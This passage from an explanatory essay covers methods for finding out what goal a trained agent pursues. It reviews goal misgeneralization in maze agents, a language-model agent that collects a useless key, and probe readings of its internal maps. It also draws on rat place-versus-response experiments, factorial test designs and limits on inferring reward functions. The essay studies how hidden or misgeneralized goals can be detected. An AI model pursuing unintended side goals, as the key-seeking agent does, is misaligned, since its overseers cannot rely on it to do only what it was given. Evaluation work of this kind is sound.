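The first and last agents each have one goal, and the other two each have two. The agent with a different goal for each background gets a perfect score for consistency because it always fails the same way on levels without a desert. The last agent pursues the intended goal throughout but gets the same score as the agent that switches goals at random.

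The measure also requires a right answer for comparison. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what it can reveal about open-ended goals and hidden objectives. For some safety questions, they removed the answer options and measured only how much the answers varied in meaning. This variation also rose with the length of reasoning, but it couldn't show what goal, if any, the model was pursuing.

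### A useless key

A more direct approach is to give a language model an explicit goal and see whether anything else attracts it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The model received a grid as text, with walls and a goal square, and chose one step at a time. Grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares.

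The model chose the best move less often in larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This is some evidence that the model was responding to the goal and the walls and hadn't learned to favour one corner, as the maze network had.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key and a locked door. When the door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%. Only about 3% of all moves were not the best available, and 75% of those went towards the key. That 75% partly reflects chance, because every step on a grid goes either towards or away from any given square, so perhaps half of these moves would have approached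 the key even if it did not attract the agent.

In a third kind of grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key. The main results don't include how often the agent took the same path when there was no key, so it may have slightly preferred that path even without the key.

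The agent may have wanted the key as well as the goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the instructions competed with associations from training, where keys usually mean progress in a game. But the instructions also explained what keys and doors do, so an agent that wanted only to reach the goal might sometimes collect a key in case it needed one. Testers could distinguish these explanations by telling the agent that the key opens nothing. If it still went out of its way for the key, a mistaken belief would be a less likely explanation.

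Arghal and colleagues also looked for the agent's beliefs in its activations. They trained probes to predict what each square of the grid contained, and the more accurate kind was right about 70% of the time. The resulting maps labelled several squares near the real goal as the goal. But even in the largest grids, the square predicted most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one.

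On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were the best ones according to these decoded maps. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were also the best ones according to the maps. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been sensible moves based on a poor map, though some would match the map by luck because an open grid often has two equally good moves. An observer who saw only the behaviour would have counted all these mistakes as evidence against the goal.

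The probes could also predict some of what the agent would do next. A probe predicted the next step correctly 41.5% of the time before the agent reasoned about its move and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the agent reasoned, a probe predicted all of the next five steps correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. After reasoning, the maps' accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning may shift the model's focus from the layout of the grid to its next move.

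None of this establishes that the agent used the maps or plans to decide. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the agent's choices only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Editing a single layer at the points where they had read the maps had no effect. In the maze network, by contrast, changing a single activation could send the mouse to a different place. The probes also had no category for keys, so they couldn't show whether the model represented the useless key as a goal.

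The study tested only one model, so it can't show whether the key would attract a more capable model less strongly. A more capable model might ignore the key because it had a more unified goal, or because it was better at recognizing that there was no door. To compare models, researchers would need objects that still attract an agent even when it recognizes that they are useless.

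## What a decorrelation test can show when an agent has no single goal

How strongly an object seems to attract an agent depends on where testers put it. The language-model agent that Arghal and colleagues studied picked up a useless key much more often when it lay on one of two equally short paths. Similarly, a test that sets two cues against each other shows which disposition controlled the agent's behaviour in one layout, with cues of a certain strength, but not what other dispositions the agent has. Psychologists took about a decade to settle a similar dispute about rats.

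### Going to a place or making a turn

In the 1940s, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Clark Hull disagreed about what a rat learns when it learns to find food in a maze. Hull thought it acquired habits, such as turning right at the junction, while Tolman thought it learned where the food was and used that knowledge to get there. In *Place vs. Response Learning*, Goodman (2021) recounts the experiments that followed.

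Tolman's laboratory started rats from either of two opposite arms of a plus-shaped maze. In one task the food was always in the same place, so the correct turn depended on where the rat started. In the other, the experimenters moved the food so that the same turn always led to it. Rats learned the first task much faster, and Tolman's team concluded that heading for a place was the simpler and more primitive disposition.

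Hugh Blodgett, a former student of Tolman's, and his colleague McCutchan then ran what amounts to a decorrelation test. Their rats always started in one arm and found the food in another, so either disposition would lead them to the food. The only landmark was a reflective disc ten inches across. When the researchers moved the disc to the opposite side of the room, most rats still made their usual turn. The researchers concluded that the turning disposition was stronger.

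Other laboratories got mixed results too. Restle (1957), in *Discrimination of cues in mazes*, resolved the dispute by rejecting its question. In a passage Goodman quotes, Restle wrote that there is "nothing in the nature of a rat" that makes it a place learner or a response learner. A rat uses every relevant cue, and the importance of each kind of cue depends on how much of it there is and on what the rat can sense. He thought further experiments to prove that rats were naturally one or the other would be fruitless.

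Goodman lists many conditions that affect whether rats go to the place or repeat the turn. They tend to go to the place in rooms full of landmarks, and to repeat the turn in bare rooms or under stress, such as when they smell a predator. They learn places faster when trials are 30 seconds apart than when they are 15 to 30 minutes apart, while the opposite is true of turns. Two laboratories could therefore get opposite results even if their rooms differed only in landmarks.

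### A disposition that seemed to have gone

The balance also shifts with training. Packard and McGaugh's *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place* (1996) trained rats for 14 days to run from the same start to the same baited arm. On days 8 and 16, each rat got one trial from the opposite side. A rat counted as a place learner if it went to where the food had been, and as a response learner if it made its usual turn.

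Three minutes before each of these trials, the researchers injected either the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus. Some rats received salt water, which should have no effect, and others received lidocaine, an anaesthetic that temporarily silences the injected brain region.

| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Place | Turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Turn |
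| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Place | Place |

When Packard and McGaugh silenced the caudate nucleus on day 16, rats went to the place again, so they had kept that disposition even though it no longer controlled what they did. Silencing the hippocampus on day 8 left rats with no preference, so the turning habit was not yet strong enough to take over. Only one disposition was strong on day 8, and both were strong on day 16. The salt-water rats' behaviour on the two days does not show this difference, and on its own it could suggest that the turning habit had replaced the knowledge of the place.

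Goodman describes a similar result with two turning habits. Researchers taught animals a new turn in place of an old one, then silenced part of the prefrontal cortex. The new turn disappeared and the old one came back.

Researchers can also detect both dispositions without interfering with the brain. *Place versus response learning revisited* reports an experiment in which rats could use both the place and the turn to find food in a maze with several arms. The experimenters then rearranged the maze to test each kind of learning separately, and well-trained rats showed strong learning of both. A single conflict trial could not have shown this, because a rat can only go one way.

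Even the result of a devaluation test can depend on the layout. In one experiment that Goodman describes, mice had trained so long that they relied mostly on the turn. After the food made them ill, they still ran to find it. But when they started from the opposite arm, they made the habitual turn less often than before. So the same mice looked more driven by habit when they started from one side of the maze than from the other.

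### When the answer is not on the list

Goodman points out another problem with Blodgett and McCutchan's test. Since the disc was the only landmark, a rat that followed it might have used it to work out where the food was, or might simply have learned to run towards it. Running towards the disc would also be a habit, but the experimenters would have recorded the rat as a place learner in either case. Later experimenters put several landmarks around the maze and changed the rat's starting point instead.

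The choice between a yellow gem and a red line also left open the possibility that an agent was looking for one of the colour channels that make up yellow. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this by training 100 agents to find a yellow line on a black background, then offering them a red line and a green one. The two lines have the same shape and neither is yellow, so an agent seeking lines or yellow things would have no reason to prefer either. Yet some agents preferred the red line and about as many preferred the green one. Many others had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

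If the green channel explains the original result, agents that prefer green lines to red lines should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because a red line is invisible in that channel. They generally did, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned both colour and shape.

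Another prediction failed outright. The researchers trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background. Because the line is visible only in the red channel, they expected no goal misgeneralization. But when they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half went for each. They say they can't explain this. Adding the colour channel improved the list of candidates, but the list is still incomplete.

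The agents in each of these experiments were trained the same way except for the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Changing the seed could change the preference. In a larger experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line and tested each on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

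A strong preference over 1,000 levels is not due to chance in testing, but a single case is little evidence of how common agents with that preference are. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. If it is 1 in 500, a laboratory that trains five agents has a 1% chance of seeing one. It would need to train about 1,500 agents for a 95% chance.

Searching through hundreds of agents also turns up meaningless oddities. One agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, which looks like the circular preferences that make an agent exploitable. The preferences were so weak that Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss the circle as an artefact. An agent with no preference among three objects would show a circle about a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes of the three pairwise comparisons are circular.

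### Testing every combination

A better test would vary each cue separately and try every combination, which statisticians call a factorial design. Suppose an agent trained in an arena where a coin and a gem always lay side by side. In the test, each object can be absent, near (10 steps away) or far (30 steps away), which gives nine combinations, or cells. Testers run 100 episodes in each cell, and each episode ends when the agent picks up an object or runs out of time. The results below are invented.

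| Coin | Gem | Took coin | Took gem | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | – | – | 100 |
| Near | Absent | 97 | – | 3 |
| Far | Absent | 91 | – | 9 |
| Absent | Near | – | 95 | 5 |
| Absent | Far | – | 14 | 86 |
| Near | Near | 60 | 37 | 3 |
| Near | Far | 94 | 3 | 3 |
| Far | Near | 20 | 76 | 4 |
| Far | Far | 86 | 5 | 9 |

A laboratory that tested the agent only with the coin near and the gem far would report that it wants the coin, while one that tested it only with the positions swapped would report that it wants the gem.

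A main effect is the average change in behaviour when one factor changes. With both objects present, the agent takes the coin in an average of 77% of episodes when the coin is near (the mean of 60 and 94) and 53% when it is far (the mean of 20 and 86), so the main effect of the coin's distance is 24 percentage points. The main effect of the gem's distance is 50 points, since the agent takes the coin in an average of 40% of episodes when the gem is near and 90% when it is far.

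Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Moving the coin away lowers the rate by 40 points when the gem is near (from 60% to 20%), but by only 8 points when the gem is far (from 94% to 86%). The interaction is the difference, 32 points. Part of it would appear in almost any agent, because a rate of 94% has little room to rise.

All these figures have a margin of error. For a rate p measured in n independent episodes, the 95% margin is about

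±1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a rate of 60% in 100 episodes, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.24 ÷ 100), or roughly 10 points, so the true rate could plausibly be 50% or 70%. Halving the margin would take 400 episodes. The main effects have margins of about 7 points, because each uses all four cells that contain both objects. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so its margin is about 15 points, and a test of this size could easily miss an interaction of 10 points.

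### Does the table show two goals?

The agent prefers a near coin to a near gem, but a near gem to a far coin. A single goal could produce this switch. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the example of an agent with one fixed reward function that normally goes to the more valuable of two squares, but goes to the less valuable one when it is at most 4 steps away and the more valuable one is at least 11 steps away.

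The two layouts in which the coin and the gem are equally far away are more informative. In episodes where the agent took one of the objects, it took the coin 62% of the time when both were near and 95% when both were far. If the agent assigned a fixed value to each object and a fixed penalty to each step, moving both objects 20 steps further away would lower their appeal by the same amount and leave the choice unchanged. If it discounted distant rewards, both values would shrink by the same factor. The coin would then be worth more by a smaller margin, so an agent that sometimes makes mistakes should take it less reliably. The agent instead took the coin more reliably when both objects were far, so neither kind of fixed goal fits.

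The cells with one object help to explain why. The agent fetches a lone coin from anywhere, but it hardly ever fetches a lone gem that is far away. It may have reached the gem by accident in the 14 cases. Testers can check this by counting how often the agent crosses the same square when there is no gem on it. If it does so in 12 episodes out of 100, there is no clear evidence that a far gem attracts the agent.

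"It wants coins at any distance, and gems only when they are near" describes the whole table well, but the agent might instead want gems at any distance and fail to notice the far ones. In the maze where Koch and colleagues offered the gem and the red line, shrinking the picture sometimes made an object vanish before the agent saw it. Testers should therefore look at the picture the agent receives. They could also make the far gem larger, although this would change the cue's strength as well as its visibility.

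The design leaves open whether the agent has a single goal. If the agent had taken the coin in at least 95 of 100 episodes in each of the six cells that contained one, and had reached lone gems no more often than by accident, "it wants the coin" would summarise the table accurately. The table would also support that summary much better than a single conflict test would, because it would show that the gem didn't attract the agent even when the gem was alone.

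### Layouts, training runs and "neither"

The margin of 10 points assumes 100 independent episodes. Suppose the testers used ten layouts and played each ten times. If the agent always does the same thing in a given layout, the repeats add nothing, and the 60% comes from six layouts out of ten. The margin is then about 30 points. In general,

effective episodes = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where m is the number of episodes per layout and ρ is the correlation between episodes in the same layout. With n = 100 and m = 10, a correlation of 0.3 leaves only 27 effective episodes and a margin of about 18 points.

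Some repeats are still useful because they show whether chance affects the agent's choice. Playing each of fifty layouts twice would show this, with a margin of error of at most 14 percentage points.

Arghal and colleagues used a design of this kind to measure how well their agent navigated. They combined five grid sizes with six wall densities, generated ten random grids for each combination, and ran the agent ten times on each grid, for a total of 3,000 runs. Once they allowed for grid size and wall density, they found an interaction in which distance from the goal substantially affected the agent's accuracy only in the larger grids.

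Testing one trained agent, even over many episodes, teaches the testers only about that agent. To draw conclusions about the training procedure, they need several agents trained with different seeds, and they should report a separate table for each. If six agents out of ten always take the coin and four never do, the 60% average describes none of them. Ten seeds would bring the test to 9,000 episodes, which is small for this field. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran more than 10 million in their simplified maze.

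The "neither" column records failures, which a score like shape bias leaves out. Packard and McGaugh's design had no such column and labeled each rat by the arm it entered, so a rat that chose at random still counted as a place learner or a response learner. Only the group's lack of preference between the arms showed that rats were choosing at random.

Average episode length cannot fully replace a count of failures. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that an agent can do well on more than half of the levels and get stuck on the rest. Its mean episode length might then be 200 steps even though its median is 4. They rarely saw this, but counting failed runs would reveal it immediately.

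In the cell where both objects were invisible, a few of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents still reached them in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random. These agents must have had some efficient way of covering the maze, so reaching an object quickly is weak evidence that they were seeking it.

### What an observer can learn by choosing environments

Amin and Singh prove that, under certain conditions, an observer can recover an agent's goal exactly from its behavior in enough well-chosen environments. The agent must behave optimally for the same reward function in every environment. In the simplest version, the observer can also decide where each action leads and see what the agent would do from every state, such as every square of a grid.

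No experiment can determine the scale of the rewards or a constant added to all of them. Experiments also can't rule out that the agent values all states equally, because every behaviour would then be optimal for it. Amin and Singh set both problems aside, assign 0 to the worst state and 1 to the best, and find the other values in two stages.

1. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent choose within each pair. Half of the candidates for the best state drop out in each experiment. With 100 states, seven experiments find the best one, and seven more find the worst.
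2. The observer then offers every other state for certain against a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent prefers the state to a 50% chance of the best, that state is worth at least 0.5. The observer next tries a 75% chance, and so on. Each experiment halves the remaining range for all states at once, so seven are enough to find every value to within 0.01.

The whole procedure takes about 21 experiments, and the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Amin and Singh also consider a more realistic observer who can only build walls in a 10 × 10 grid. In their simulations, one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. From a single maze, the best standard method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 on average.

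The procedure can give a badly misleading result if the agent's goal depends on the context. Suppose an agent wants coins when there are walls nearby and gems in the open. The observer has to build an environment to compare the two objects, and whether it has walls determines which object the agent prefers. The procedure doesn't repeat earlier comparisons in other surroundings, so it can return a single reward function for an agent that has no fixed one.

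Suppose the observer repeats the comparison and gets the opposite answer. A fixed reward function fits both answers only if it values coins and gems equally. The observer would then conclude that the agent is indifferent between them, although it has a clear preference in each setting.

One remedy is to count a coin beside a wall and a coin in the open as different states. This restores a fixed reward function, but each extra feature with two values doubles the number of states. With 20 such features, each original state becomes about a million. The number of experiments would grow slowly, but the observer would need to see what the agent does in every state. The observer also has to know which features matter, which Dorn and colleagues often could not work out even in a simple environment. Arghal and colleagues think Amin and Singh's assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language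 models.

### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

Testers may not need to know an agent's exact goal if they can rule out certain actions in advance. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate when this is possible. They assume that the agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to its model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where people have observed it. Testers can then rule out an action if some other action is better according to every model that fits the data.

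In the main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. People consider using it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed, improved level. In the original environment, 40 of every 100 patients already had that level. All 40 recovered on treatment B, and 20 of them recovered on treatment A.

Neither treatment can be ruled out, even though B may look clearly better, because nobody has seen how the other 60 patients would respond with the drug. The system's model may imply that all 60 would recover on A and none on B. The system would then expect 80 recoveries with A and 40 with B, and choose A. Or its model may imply the reverse, in which case it would expect 20 recoveries with A and 100 with B, and choose B. Both models fit everything anyone has observed.

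If 80 of the 100 patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same recovery rates, B would lead to at least 80 recoveries and A to at most 60, so the system would certainly choose B. In this example, we can predict the system's choice only when the familiar cases make up more than two-thirds of the total.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range of possible behaviour, which is a good reason to test many layouts. But if the agent knows that part of the environment has changed but not how, its past behaviour does not narrow the range at all.

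These results assume the agent's utility is known, whereas a decorrelation test is meant to discover it. Bellot and colleagues discuss an agent that has learned a proxy for the utility that observers measure. Observers can rule nothing out unless they assume something about how the two are related. Suppose that at least 90% of patients who recover by the official measure also recover by the system's own measure. The system could then at worst see treatment B as 64 points worse than A, compared with 40 points when observers know its utility exactly, so the range is wider but observers can still rule some values out.

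The results also don't cover agents that act from habit. A rat that always turns right is very easy to predict, even though it may choose an action that no planner with a sensible model would choose.

Using a table of results like the one for the coin and the gem requires no assumption about planning. The table supports predictions best for new layouts made from the same objects, at distances the testers have tried, and for the same trained agent. Predictions can fail even between two tested distances. The agent takes a lone gem in 95% of episodes at 10 steps and in 14% at 30, but these results give little indication of the rate at 20 steps. The rate might fall gradually or drop suddenly at 12 steps. Testers can write down a prediction for 20 steps, run 100 new episodes and check whether the result falls within the margin of error. If several such predictions succeed, testers have reason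 to trust the table for other distances in that range.

Researchers have much less reason to trust a table of an agent's test results when a third object appears, the background changes in a way they never tested, or the agent faces a danger absent from the test. They also need to repeat the test after further training. A table based on Packard and McGaugh's rats on day 8 would have predicted the wrong arm on day 16, although the maze and the food's location had not changed.
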